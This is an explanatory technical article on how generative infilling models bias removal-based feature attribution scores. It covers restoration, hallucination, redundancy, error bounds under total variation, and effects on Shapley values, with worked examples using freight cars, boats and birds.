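# When the Infilling Model Distorts the Explanation: Generator Bias and Hallucination in Feature Attribution

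## Why an explanation by infilling depends on two models

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a patch of pixels, a word or a table column, contributed to it. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the picture. A biologist can use the heatmap to check whether a model that finds seals in drone photographs responds to the seals or to the ice around them.

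Many of these methods remove part of the input, run the model again, and treat the change in its output as that part's contribution. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods of this kind, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. Removal is the hard step. An image classifier accepts only complete images, so the method has to replace a removed patch with something else, and the choice of replacement can decide the result.

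### A freight car and a grey square

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example using a photograph of a freight car. The classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, gave the class "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square 29 pixels wide lowered the probability to 0.391. The difference, 0.441, is the attribution score of the covered area. Repeating the measurement across the whole picture, moving the square three pixels at a time, produces a heatmap of scores.

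The same photograph shows the problem with using grey to hide parts of an image. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out chunks of the background and left the car in view, the probability dropped to 0.003. The classifier's training data probably included no pictures like that, so its output here is likely a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the surroundings matter more to the classifier than the car does.

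Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted to imitate natural changes to a scene, but they had no access to the process that generates images, so they used a constant colour, random noise and blur as fillers. With these, they searched for the smallest region whose deletion makes the classifier lose the class. (Their "preservation" search instead looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the class.) The deletion search often produced unnatural patterns instead of removing an object. In one image it left a pole intact and added sharp marks to the sky, and in another it drew swirls along the rim of a cup. These patterns lowered the class score by triggering errors in the network, so they were poor evidence of which objects the network relies on. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by forcing the masks to be smooth and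 jittering them slightly, but the filler was still artificial.

Agarwal and Nguyen measured how greying out parts of an image affects a classifier. In 100,000 partly greyed images like those LIME generates, the classifier's top answer was one of three classes about 20.5% of the time: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. The classifier was evidently responding to the grey pattern. In another test, they placed a larger grey square wholly outside the object. The class probability still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a generative model filled the same square.

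Blur fails differently, by leaving too much of the object behind. After Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named the right species 26.4% of the time. The figure was 13.3% when they covered the bird with grey, 8.9% when a generative model painted over it, and 4.4% when they used noise, which produces the least natural pictures of the four methods. A low recognition rate alone therefore does not show that the bird was removed cleanly, since the classifier can also fail because the picture no longer makes sense.

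### Filling the hole with something plausible

A generative model learns from a large body of data what usually occurs together, so it can fill a gap with content that fits the surroundings. In an early example, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) used a simple statistical model of small image patches. They hid a patch, drew ten replacements that suited the neighbouring pixels, and averaged the classifier's output over the ten. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a neural inpainter that could fill large and scattered regions. They argued that a classifier's behaviour is ill-defined on images far from its training data, so explanations based on such images are unsatisfactory. If the filled image looks real, it is more like the images the classifier was trained on.

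Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, using the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace harbour seals with ice or water and then running their seal detector again. A related family of methods adds up a classifier's gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and researchers disagree about whether these methods need generators at all. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found that using plain random noise as the reference matched or beat paths from generative models. These methods never fill a hole in an image, so the result does not carry over directly to methods that remove part of an image.

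### The score in symbols

Write $f$ for the classifier, the model whose behaviour needs explaining; it returns a probability for a target class. Let $x$ be the original input and $M$ the mask, meaning the set of pixels, words or columns to remove. Everything outside the mask stays visible; call it $x_V$. The infiller $G$ is the generative model that supplies content for the masked part, and each sample $z$ that it supplies is an infill. With $K$ infills, the attribution score of the masked part is

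$$A_G(M) = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_V, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim G(\cdot \mid x_V).$$

The score is the classifier's output on the original minus its average output over the infilled versions. Suppose $f$ gives the original a probability of 0.90 and gives four infilled versions 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40. The average is 0.25, so the score is 0.65. Some methods, including those of Zintgraf and Chang, use the difference between log-odds instead of probabilities, which changes the scale but not the logic.

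The average matters because a single infill can mislead. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues replaced seals with boats, the detector found no seal in one replacement but reported a seal with confidence 0.45 in another that looked much like it.

Ideally the infills would follow the true conditional distribution $p(x_M \mid x_V)$, which describes how the masked part varies among real inputs that share the same visible part. If three in ten real photographs with this exact stretch of shoreline have a boat in the gap, then three in ten infills should have one too. Covert and colleagues supported this ideal by proving that, for a given data distribution, averaging the classifier's output over the matching conditional distribution is the only way to extend it to partial inputs without breaking the laws of probability. A grey patch also meets this condition, but only for an imaginary data distribution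 in which the hidden pixels are always grey.

Many explanations combine a large number of such differences. The best known combination is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the classifier's average output when that feature becomes visible alongside a set of other visible features, taken as a weighted average over all possible sets. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) give the weight of each set $S$ as $|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!/m!$, where $m$ is the total number of features.

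When the infiller supplies the hidden features, it affects this average at every set of visible features except the full set. It has to fill small gaps in a nearly complete input and also generate almost an entire input from a single visible feature.

### What the infiller contributes

An attribution score depends on $G$ as well as $f$, though people read it as a statement about $f$. The first term in the formula, $f(x)$, doesn't involve $G$, but the second measures how $f$ responds to inputs that $G$ generated. Using a different infiller can therefore change the score even when the classifier, photograph and mask stay the same. Readers can't tell from the score alone which model was responsible for it.

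In the seal study, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues removed the seals from 44 images, and the detector then found no seal in 36 of them. They concluded that the detector relies on the animals' shape, which is reasonable for those 36. The count alone does not explain why detections persisted in the other eight. The detector may respond to the surrounding ice, the mask may have missed the edge of an animal, or Stable Diffusion may have painted something that resembles a seal. Only the first would be a finding about the detector rather than the editing. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues list the built-in expectations of diffusion models and the quality of the masks among their caveats.

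Chang and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the performance of their method is "upper-bounded" by how well the generative model captures the conditional distribution, and they expected the bound to rise as generative modelling improved. Covert and colleagues likewise note that a generator yields the true conditional distribution if its training has reached the optimum. No real generator meets that condition, so the reliability of the explanation depends on how close an infiller needs to come, and on whether progress in image generation brings infillers closer.

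Generators have improved greatly since 2018, which gives reasonable grounds for optimism. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used the image model Nano Banana 2 to make 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes, each with an object missing, to compare how people and AI models describe a scene with and without the object. They report that neither the people nor the models noticed traces of the editing, and that the traces left by inpainters from a few years earlier were hard to ignore.

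An infiller can produce convincing images without matching the correct distribution. If it painted a realistic boat into every stretch of empty water, each image would look right, but boats would appear far too often across the set. Wen and colleagues also had a different task, since they wanted the object gone and discarded images in which it remained. That is a sensible way to see what a scene looks like without the object, but it does not sample from $p$, which allows the object to come back as often as it does in real data. A generator can therefore get much better at deleting objects on request without getting any closer to the distribution the formula requires.

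Newer generators still have the old weaknesses. Wen and colleagues excluded masks that covered more than 30% of the image to avoid severe hallucination (content that the visible part of the scene does not support). Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, restricted their tests to selected classes because Stable Diffusion cannot draw some of the finer categories that classifiers distinguish. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) reports that a leftover shadow or the outline of the mask can make a modern inpainter redraw the removed object. Chang expects the scores to come to depend on the classifier alone as infillers improve, but this still needs to be tested.

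### Three reasons for a low score

The problem is easiest to see when a region's score is near zero, which suggests, perhaps correctly, that the region does not matter to the classifier. If $f$ ignores the masked pixels altogether, every infill gives $f(x)$, so the score is exactly zero regardless of the infiller's quality.

This guarantee covers a single mask and does not extend to Shapley values. If a lending model uses income and ignores postcode, revealing the postcode still narrows the range of plausible incomes. This shifts the model's average output, so the postcode receives some attribution even with a perfect infiller. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this as a potentially undesirable property of sampling from the conditional distribution.

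A score can also be low because the rest of the input makes the hidden part easy to predict. In the freight car example, if the square hides the middle of the car and leaves both ends in view, real photographs with those ends almost always show more freight car in between. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter was right to complete the car. The score for the hidden pixels will then be small even if the classifier relies on them heavily. A perfect infiller would also produce this redundancy effect. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, a feature must both matter for the class and be hard to predict from its neighbours to score highly.

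They counted it as an advantage that infilling from context gives little importance to pixels anyone could guess from their neighbours. When they instead filled the gaps with patches from other photographs, regardless of context, the heatmap for a saxophone marked such pixels as important. Covert and colleagues point out a drawback of infilling from context, which is that each feature in a related group can score near zero even though the group matters a great deal. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither way of removing features is right in general. Someone who wants to know which inputs the model's calculation uses may prefer to break the links between features, while someone who wants to know what information the features carry will want to keep them. Breaking the links also brings back the unnatural inputs that generative infilling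 was supposed to avoid.

The third possible reason for a low score is restoration. Suppose we hide the entire freight car and leave only the track and the yard visible. Real photographs of such a yard sometimes have a car in that spot and sometimes have bare rails, but suppose the infiller paints a car nearly every time. The classifier still predicts a freight car, so the score falls to almost nothing, even though $f$ depends on the car and the visible scene does not settle whether one is there. The low score is due to $G$. Contamination is the part of a score that comes from the infiller's departure from the true conditional distribution. Of the three reasons for a low score, only restoration is contamination, though other departures can raise a score. A low score can also have more than one cause. If real yards have a car in that spot more often than not, some of the shortfall is redundancy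 and only the rest is contamination.

Someone who suspects that $f$ ignores a region can check with $f$ alone, by filling the gap with many kinds of content and seeing whether the output changes. Redundancy and restoration are much harder to tell apart. In both cases the car reappears in the infill, the picture looks right and the classifier returns a high probability. The two cases differ in how often real images with this visible part have a car in the gap, and for almost any photograph there is no second real image with exactly the same visible part to compare.

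## How an infiller's error changes the attribution score

For a photograph, nobody knows how often real images with the same surroundings would have the object in the gap. In an invented example, we can set that frequency, calculate how much a bad infiller changes the score, and see which properties of the infiller and classifier matter.

### The size of the error

Suppose the number of infills is so large that chance plays no part. Let $A_p$ be the correct score, the one that infills from the true conditional distribution $p$ would give. Subtracting it from the score under $G$ removes $f(x)$:

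$$A_G(M) - A_p(M) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[f(x_V, z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}[f(x_V, z)].$$

The right-hand side is the average output over real completions minus the average output over infills, which is how much the infiller's error changes the score.

Its size has a limit, which depends on the total variation distance between $p$ and $G$. To calculate this distance, take the difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $G$ give to each possible completion, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total:

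$$\mathrm{TV}(p, G) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| p(z \mid x_V) - G(z \mid x_V) \right|.$$

(For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.) The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no completion in common. It also equals the smallest share of infills that someone would have to swap for other content to turn $G$ into $p$. Each swap changes the classifier's output by at most 1, because $f$ is a probability. If a fifth of the infills need swapping, the average can therefore move by at most 0.2, and in general

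$$|A_G(M) - A_p(M)| \le \mathrm{TV}(p, G).$$

If the outputs of $f$ on all the completions that $p$ or $G$ can produce lie within a range of width $r$, the error is at most $r \times \mathrm{TV}(p, G)$, so the limit is tighter when $f$ varies less. A classifier that ignores the masked pixels has $r = 0$, so the error is zero for any infiller.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses the same kind of bound to compare average predictions under two conditional distributions. Its bound is twice as large for a classifier because its assumptions also allow outputs down to −1. Log-odds scores have no such limit. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so a small infiller error can look very large when the prediction is near certainty.

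The total variation distance describes the worst case over all possible classifiers. For photographs it may well be close to 1, because generated images can differ from real ones in fine noise that no person would notice, and a limit of 1 does not rule out an error of any size. The actual error depends on whether the classifier reacts to the differences. If an infiller paints every hull blue, the distance is large, but the error is zero for a classifier that ignores colour. The error can be large even when the picture looks perfect, if the classifier reacts to a faint texture that the infiller leaves behind.

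### A boat on the water

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to the class "boat" for a photograph of a boat, and we mask the boat. Among real photographs with the same visible water, 30% have a boat in the masked region, and the classifier gives those 0.85. The other 70% show open water, and it gives those 0.10. The average probability over real completions is $0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.325$, so the correct score is $0.90 - 0.325 = 0.575$.

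If the infiller instead paints a boat 80% of the time and open water otherwise, the average rises to $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.70$, and the score falls to 0.20. The table adds three infillers that each always paint the same thing, including one that paints a dock, for which the classifier outputs 0.02.

| Infiller | Distance from $p$ | Average output | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
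| Matches real photographs | 0 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0 |
| Boat 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.375 |
| Always a boat | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.525 |
| Always open water | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.225 |
| Always a dock | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.88 | +0.305 |

The dock painter is as inaccurate as an infiller can be, since real photographs of this scene never have a dock there. But it causes a smaller error in the attribution score than the infiller that always restores the boat. The classifier treats a dock much like open water, so most of the dock painter's mistakes barely change the score.

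If the infiller restores the boat every time, the score is 0.05. A second classifier that uses only the water would output 0.90 for the original and every infilled version, so its score would be exactly 0. The two results would look almost the same on a heatmap, even though the first classifier's output falls from 0.85 to 0.10 when the boat is missing and the second doesn't use the boat at all.

A score can also be correct by luck. An infiller that paints a boat 35% of the time, a dock 47% and open water 18% gives an average of 0.325 to three decimal places, and hence the correct score, even though nearly half its pictures contain a dock, which never occurs there. The same infiller can give the wrong score for a different classifier. If a classifier mistook docks for boats and gave them 0.60, but otherwise behaved identically, its score from this infiller would be 0.30, although the correct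 score would still be 0.575.

### Which way the score moves

The attribution score is too low when the classifier's average output is higher on the infills than on real completions, and too high when it is lower. In the boat example, the average output on real completions is 0.325. An infiller that too often produces content scoring above 0.325 makes the boat seem less important than it is, and one that too often produces content scoring below 0.325 makes it seem more important.

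Restoration therefore lowers scores, while hallucination can raise or lower them. The invented dock raised the score for the classifier that gave docks 0.02 and would lower it for the one that gave them 0.60. The infills alone don't show which way the score moved, so anyone checking an explanation also needs the classifier's output on each infill.

The infiller that always paints open water works like an object-removal tool, and its score of 0.80 is too high when judged against $p$. The score instead measures how the classifier responds when there is no boat.

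An infiller's errors can also change the ranking of regions in the heatmap if they are larger in some regions than in others. Suppose a stretch of shoreline in the same photograph has a correct score of 0.30, and the infiller makes no error there. The boat should rank first, at 0.575. With the infiller that paints a boat 80% of the time, the boat's score drops to 0.20 and the shoreline ranks first. A reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the shoreline.

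### One infill or many

Not every method averages over infills. Covert and colleagues list filling the gap with a generative model separately from averaging over the conditional distribution. In the boat example, one infill from a perfect infiller gives a score of 0.05 with probability 0.3 and 0.80 with probability 0.7, but never the average of 0.575. The standard deviation of the score is 0.34 with one infill, 0.11 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. A single infill also doesn't show how often the infiller paints a boat, which is what separates a faithful infiller from one that restores too much. If the infiller always returns its single most likely completion, repeating the run doesn't help, because in this example it would return open water and give a score of 0.80 every time.

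Averaging cures only the random part of the error. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, separate the two parts in a bound for a learned sampler. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, the expected absolute error in the average output over $K$ infills is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2K}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the sampler's own departure from the true distribution. The first term is 0.40 for ten infills and 0.13 for a hundred, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about 630. The second term stays the same however many infills the user draws. In a small test with three noisy sine waves as features, Lu and colleagues found this pattern: the sampling error shrank as they drew more samples, while the approximation error stayed fixed for each combination of features. For samplers built on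 a variational autoencoder, a common type of generative model, their bound has a further fixed term, because one shared network has to approximate the answer for every input.

The bound offers limited reassurance because Lu and colleagues assume that the ratio between the sampler's probability density and the true one is close to 1. This assumption excludes the infiller that paints a boat 80% of the time, whose ratio for boats is 2.7. They defend the assumption with theorems showing that networks like theirs can approximate a very wide class of functions. Those theorems establish that a good enough network exists, but they don't guarantee that training will find it.

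More infills can even add false confidence. If the infiller always restores the boat, a thousand infills will all give about 0.05, and a user who takes their tiny spread as the margin of error will think the result is precise.

In methods that square the difference, using too few infills biases the result as well as making it noisy. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) studies a measure of this type, which averages squared differences over a whole dataset. With $B$ infills, the squared difference is too high on average by the variance of $f$ over the infills divided by $B$. In the boat example, the correct squared difference is 0.331, but a single infill gives 0.449 on average. Gnasso corrects this by splitting the infills into two independent halves, computing the difference for each half, and multiplying the two results. The random errors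 then cancel on average, though any error in the infiller remains.

### Carrying the error into Shapley values

A Shapley value combines many averages, one for each set $S$ of visible features. Let $e(S)$ be the error that the infiller causes in the average for $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the differences between these averages with and without $i$, so its error is the same weighted average of $e(S \cup \{i\}) - e(S)$. If no average is off by more than $\varepsilon$, no Shapley value is off by more than $2\varepsilon$. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which pieces of context to keep, proves this bound with an added term for sampling only some feature orderings. Lin and colleagues show that other summaries, such as leaving out one feature at a time, are also fixed linear combinations of these averages, so infiller errors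 affect them similarly.

The total variation bound lets us take $\varepsilon$ to be the largest distance between $p$ and $G$ over all sets of visible features. This distance is hard to keep small because the infiller sometimes has to generate almost the whole input. In practice, the error in the attribution score may be much smaller than $2\varepsilon$, since errors of the same size and sign at $S$ and $S \cup \{i\}$ cancel.

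The Shapley values of all the features add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over the data. If that average is right, the errors in the individual Shapley values add up to zero, so the infiller's mistakes move credit from one feature to another.

Gnasso measured such a shift with simulated data, using importance scores that also have a fixed total. Two of the five features were most strongly related to each other at low values, but the sampler assumed a standard Gaussian relationship. One of the pair's scores was 0.109 too low and the other was 0.094 too high, while the errors for the three unrelated features were at most 0.026. The 95% confidence intervals for the pair contained the true value only 80% and 88% of the time.

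Gnasso also proves a general limit on the error in a feature's importance, proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. The limit goes to zero as the assumed relationship approaches the true one, but it is too loose to guarantee that a real infiller's scores are accurate. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.7 when the divergence is only 0.01, while no feature's importance on this measure can exceed 0.25.

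Simulations give more useful figures than the bounds do, at least for tables. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) generated eight features from a known Gaussian distribution so that they could calculate the true Shapley values and compare each method's estimates with them. Methods that assumed Gaussian data did best, but they became notably worse when the data came from a different distribution. Several of the other strong methods used no infills and instead trained a second model to predict the classifier's average output directly from the visible features. Their explanations therefore don't require realistic infills, but they still depend on a second model that can be wrong.

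### Too little data and wrong assumptions

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, divide the error in a Shapley value according to its cause. Let $\phi$ be the true value, $\hat\phi_N$ the estimate from $N$ rows of data, and $\hat\phi_\infty$ the estimate that the same method would reach with unlimited data. Then

$$\hat\phi_N - \phi = \underbrace{(\hat\phi_N - \hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty - \phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

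Observation bias comes from having too little data, and structural bias from wrong assumptions that more data would not correct.

Their example of observation bias uses the model $f = 10x_2$ with two independent features, each with a mean of 0. The dataset has 100 rows, including an outlier at $(5, 1)$, where the model's output is 10. To explain that output, the method needs the model's average output when only $x_1 = 5$ is visible. The correct average is 0, because $x_1$ carries no information about $x_2$. But the outlier is the only row with $x_1 = 5$, so the method fills in $x_2 = 1$ and gets 10.

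With neither feature visible, the average output is about 0. With $x_2$ visible, it is 10 whether or not $x_1$ is also visible. Revealing $x_1$ first appears to raise the output by 10, and revealing it second raises it by 0. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of these two changes, which is 5 instead of the correct 0. The feature $x_2$ also gets 5 when it should get 10, so half its credit goes to a feature that does not affect the output. In infilling, this error is called restoration, because the method has memorised one row and puts back exactly what the mask removed.

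A larger dataset helps only where it has enough similar rows. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise to two real datasets, with values near 0 in 999 rows out of 1,000 and near 10 in the rest. They trained a neural network on the full training sets, 15,379 rows of bike-rental records and 32,561 rows of census records, to estimate the model's average output for any set of visible features. When they explained predictions for rows with the rare values, the noise column still received high importance. Unusual inputs are often the ones that most need an explanation, but an infiller has the fewest examples of them to learn from.

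Zhao and colleagues analyse structural bias in methods that replace the true conditional distribution with a simpler one, and they trace it to two sources. The first is including inputs that cannot occur, such as a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience. The second is giving possible inputs the wrong frequencies. In the boat example, the infiller that paints a dock shows the first error, and the one that paints a boat 80% of the time shows the second. Drawing more infills would not remove either error.

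Reducing one bias tends to increase the other. A flexible infiller makes fewer assumptions but needs more data to fit, while a simple one needs less data but may converge on a wrong answer. Training an image generator on a huge collection of general photographs does not necessarily solve the problem, because a generator trained on unlimited holiday pictures can still be wrong about drone photographs of sea ice. Structural bias also cannot be measured directly, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because nobody knows the true conditional distribution. It has to be estimated indirectly, from tests on real data.

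### True to the data or true to the model

All these errors are departures from $p$. That is the right standard for Zhao and colleagues because they want explanations that are true to the data, but someone who wants to understand the model may need a different standard.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate structural bias with two features that record the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$ always holds. One model computes $10x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_1 + 19x_2$. Both equal $21x_2$ on any real input, so both give 21 at the point $(2, 1)$. A method that wrongly treats the features as independent gives them scores of 20 and 1 for the first model, and 2 and 19 for the second. Zhao and colleagues count both results as errors, because the features carry identical information and should each receive 10.5.

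An engineer might still prefer the scores that assumed independence. If the sensor for $x_1$ fails and sends 0 instead of 2, the first model's output falls by 20 and the second's by 2. Those scores match both drops exactly, while the score of 10.5 matches neither. Lin and colleagues prove that exact conditional averaging gives the same scores to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, however differently they calculate. Scores computed with a perfect infiller therefore cannot show which of two interchangeable columns a model reads.

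Drawing hidden features from their true conditional distribution can also give credit to a column that the model never reads, like the postcode in the lending example. Gnasso calculated exact importance scores for the model $2x_1 + x_3$, where an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Under the true conditional distribution, $x_2$ receives 1.28 and $x_1$ receives 2.72. When the method draws hidden features independently of the visible ones, $x_2$ receives 0 and $x_1$ receives 4. Gnasso treats both sets of scores as correct answers to different questions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe the second approach as an intervention on the model's inputs rather than on the real-world quantities they represent.

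The unrealistic inputs this approach creates make deception possible. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered models to hide the models' reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, and other work showing that conditional removal can expose such a feature. An auditor who suspects such manipulation has good reason to keep the infills realistic.

The score of 5 in the outlier example is wrong for either purpose, since the model doesn't use $x_1$ and $x_1$ carries no information about the output. In other cases, whether a score is wrong depends on the purpose. Zhao and colleagues gave a model of census incomes two columns, hours and minutes worked per week, and counted it as a failure when several methods assigned all the importance to hours. If the trained model uses only the hours column, those methods describe its calculation correctly.

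The same distinction applies to the boat. If 95% of real photographs with that stretch of water had a boat in the gap, redundancy alone would lower the correct score to about 0.09. The classifier's outputs before averaging are a better test of whether it uses the boat. It gives 0.85 to infills with a boat and 0.10 to infills without one, and this difference doesn't depend on how often the infiller paints each.

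## Recognising infills that restore, invent or repeat dataset bias

The classifier's output on a single infill is hard to interpret without looking at the infill. A high probability may mean that the infiller put the object back, or that the object is gone and the surroundings are enough for the classifier to predict its class. Infillers mislead in four main ways: they restore what the mask removed, copy the visible object into the gap, invent things that the scene does not support, and repeat associations from their training data. One infill can show several of these problems, and some apparent mistakes are what a perfect infiller would produce.

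### Putting the removed object back

Developers usually train an infiller by hiding part of a photograph and adjusting the network until it reproduces the hidden part. This rewards putting objects back, but it does not by itself cause contamination, because a model that learned the task perfectly would put objects back only as often as they appear in the training photographs.

Shadows and mask outlines can lead an inpainter to redraw a removed object. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* also lists similar objects nearby and fine texture around the hole. For an attribution score, it matters which clue the inpainter used. A shadow belongs to the visible part of the photograph. Real photographs with the shadow of a freight car almost always contain the car, so a perfect infiller would paint it too, and the low score is a redundancy effect. The outline of the mask comes from the person or program that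 drew it. If they traced the car, the hole is shaped like a car, and any extra cars the infiller paints because of that shape are restoration, since the shape carries information about the removed pixels that is not in $x_V$.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, describe mask-shape bias, where an inpainter fills a hole with something that has the same silhouette. They show examples of this, sometimes with the original object restored, but do not report how often it happens. To reduce the bias, they train an inpainter on several masks for the same object, including a wider one and a rectangle, and penalise it when its predictions differ across masks. Someone producing an explanation can also use a rectangular mask without retraining the inpainter. The rectangle reveals less about the object but hides more of the scene, so the score also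 covers some background.

Inpainters also tend to complete partly visible objects. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter, DeepFill-v1, did this with the freight car, probably correctly, and the classifier's probability then dropped by less than it had with a grey square.

In *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models*, Lee, Benes and Yeh (2025) describe a similar tendency in newer models, which they call the "occlusion-free bias". They noticed that diffusion inpainters, which generate a picture by removing random noise step by step, nearly always paint an object whole. For example, an inpainter that adds a tree near a fence puts the tree in front, although it could just as well stand behind.

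Lee and colleagues used this tendency to estimate the full outline of a partly hidden object. They kept the visible part, let an inpainter fill the area around it, and traced the result. They then measured how well the traced outline overlapped the true one, dividing the shared area by the combined area. Across five datasets, outlines from the inpainter Stable Diffusion XL averaged 71.0%, and those from three other diffusion inpainters averaged between 66.6% and 70.4%. A model trained specifically for the task on more than 800,000 image pairs averaged 65.7%, and a tool that traced only the visible part averaged 59.4%.

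The result shows that general-purpose inpainters are good at finishing objects, but not how often they do so in an ordinary explanation. Lee and colleagues encouraged inpainters to complete objects by replacing the background with a blur in the object's colours and feeding some of the original image back in at every step. They don't report how often an inpainter left an object incomplete in a normal scene.

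How much this tendency distorts a score depends on how much of the object is visible. If both ends of a freight car are visible, and one in ten real photographs like this has a signal post in front of the middle that lowers the classifier's output by 0.2, an infiller that never paints posts changes the score by only 0.02. If the mask leaves only a wheel visible at its edge, the hidden area could realistically contain many more things, and an infiller that always builds a complete freight car around the wheel could make the score far less accurate.

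### What restoration looks like on a heatmap

An infill that restores a hidden part of the object makes that part look unimportant. In a sliding-square heatmap, the middle of a large object may be pale because the infiller can rebuild it from what remains. The brightest spots are then the details that the classifier uses and the infiller fails to reproduce.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, with a version of LIME, which hides random groups of pixels and estimates each group's importance from the classifier's outputs. An inpainter filled the gaps. The probability of "kuvasz" often stayed high unless the dog's eye was hidden, and the heatmaps consistently marked the eye. They treat this consistency as an advantage over grey patches, which gave heatmaps that changed with each random seed. The classifier probably does use the eye, but the heatmap cannot show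 that it uses the eye more than the coat, because the inpainter can fill in white fur from neighbouring fur more easily than it can recreate an eye.

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, describe the same problem as errors on the heatmap. Artificial fillers such as blur cause false positives, marking pixels that do not matter. Generative infills reduce these but can cause false negatives, because the infill is so similar to the original that important pixels go unmarked. Popescu and colleagues accept false negatives when the pixels are truly redundant, but worry that they also occur when the pixels are less redundant.

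They tried to avoid false negatives in images of handwritten digits by using "knockoffs", replacement values that follow the same distribution as the originals but are otherwise as unrelated to them as possible. But they made one knockoff image from each complete digit, pixel by pixel, and reused it for every mask. The generator's input therefore included strokes that a mask would later hide, so the infill could contain information about them. Knockoffs also have a different aim from sampling from $p$, which requires the infill to match the original closely whenever the context leaves little doubt about what was there.

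A common test of infillers can reward restoration. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images, filled them in, and measured the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class, counting a higher probability as better infilling. This is sensible for scattered pixels, because hiding them should not remove the object. But an infiller that redrew the labelled object in every gap would also score very well, and the test does not measure whether it would do the same when the entire object is missing.

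### How to read the bird test

Agarwal and Nguyen's test with 1,000 bird photographs comes closer, because they used a segmentation network to find the bird's outline and removed the whole bird. They recorded how often a classifier still named the species, and measured how similar each filled image was to the original using MS-SSIM and LPIPS. MS-SSIM is 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge. LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a neural network, is 0 for identical images and rises as they diverge.

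| Image | Correctly classified | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Bird blurred | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Bird greyed out | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Bird inpainted | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Bird replaced by noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that the inpainter removes the bird's features effectively. The classifier still named the right species in 89 inpainted images. The inpainter may have restored some of the bird's features, but there are other possible reasons. The segmentation network may have missed the tip of a beak or tail. The background may also reveal the species, since some birds are usually photographed on water and others on feeders. A classifier that recognised only that the image looked like a typical bird photograph would still be right about 2% of the time if it guessed among the 52 bird classes they used.

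Grey and noise fills leave the same background and missed edges as the inpainter, but they cannot paint a bird. The inpainter's recognition rate lies between theirs, so the background and missed edges could explain it without any restoration. The comparison does not rule out restoration, because grey and noise, unlike the inpainter, preserve the bird's silhouette, which helps the classifier, and make the picture unnatural, which hinders it.

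The test could also miss restoration. If the inpainter replaced a goldfinch with a sparrow, the classifier would no longer predict goldfinch, and the test would count the removal as successful. But if the classifier being explained only distinguishes birds from other animals, the sparrow would restore what the mask was meant to remove. The similarity measures would not catch this either, since a different bird can have very different pixels.

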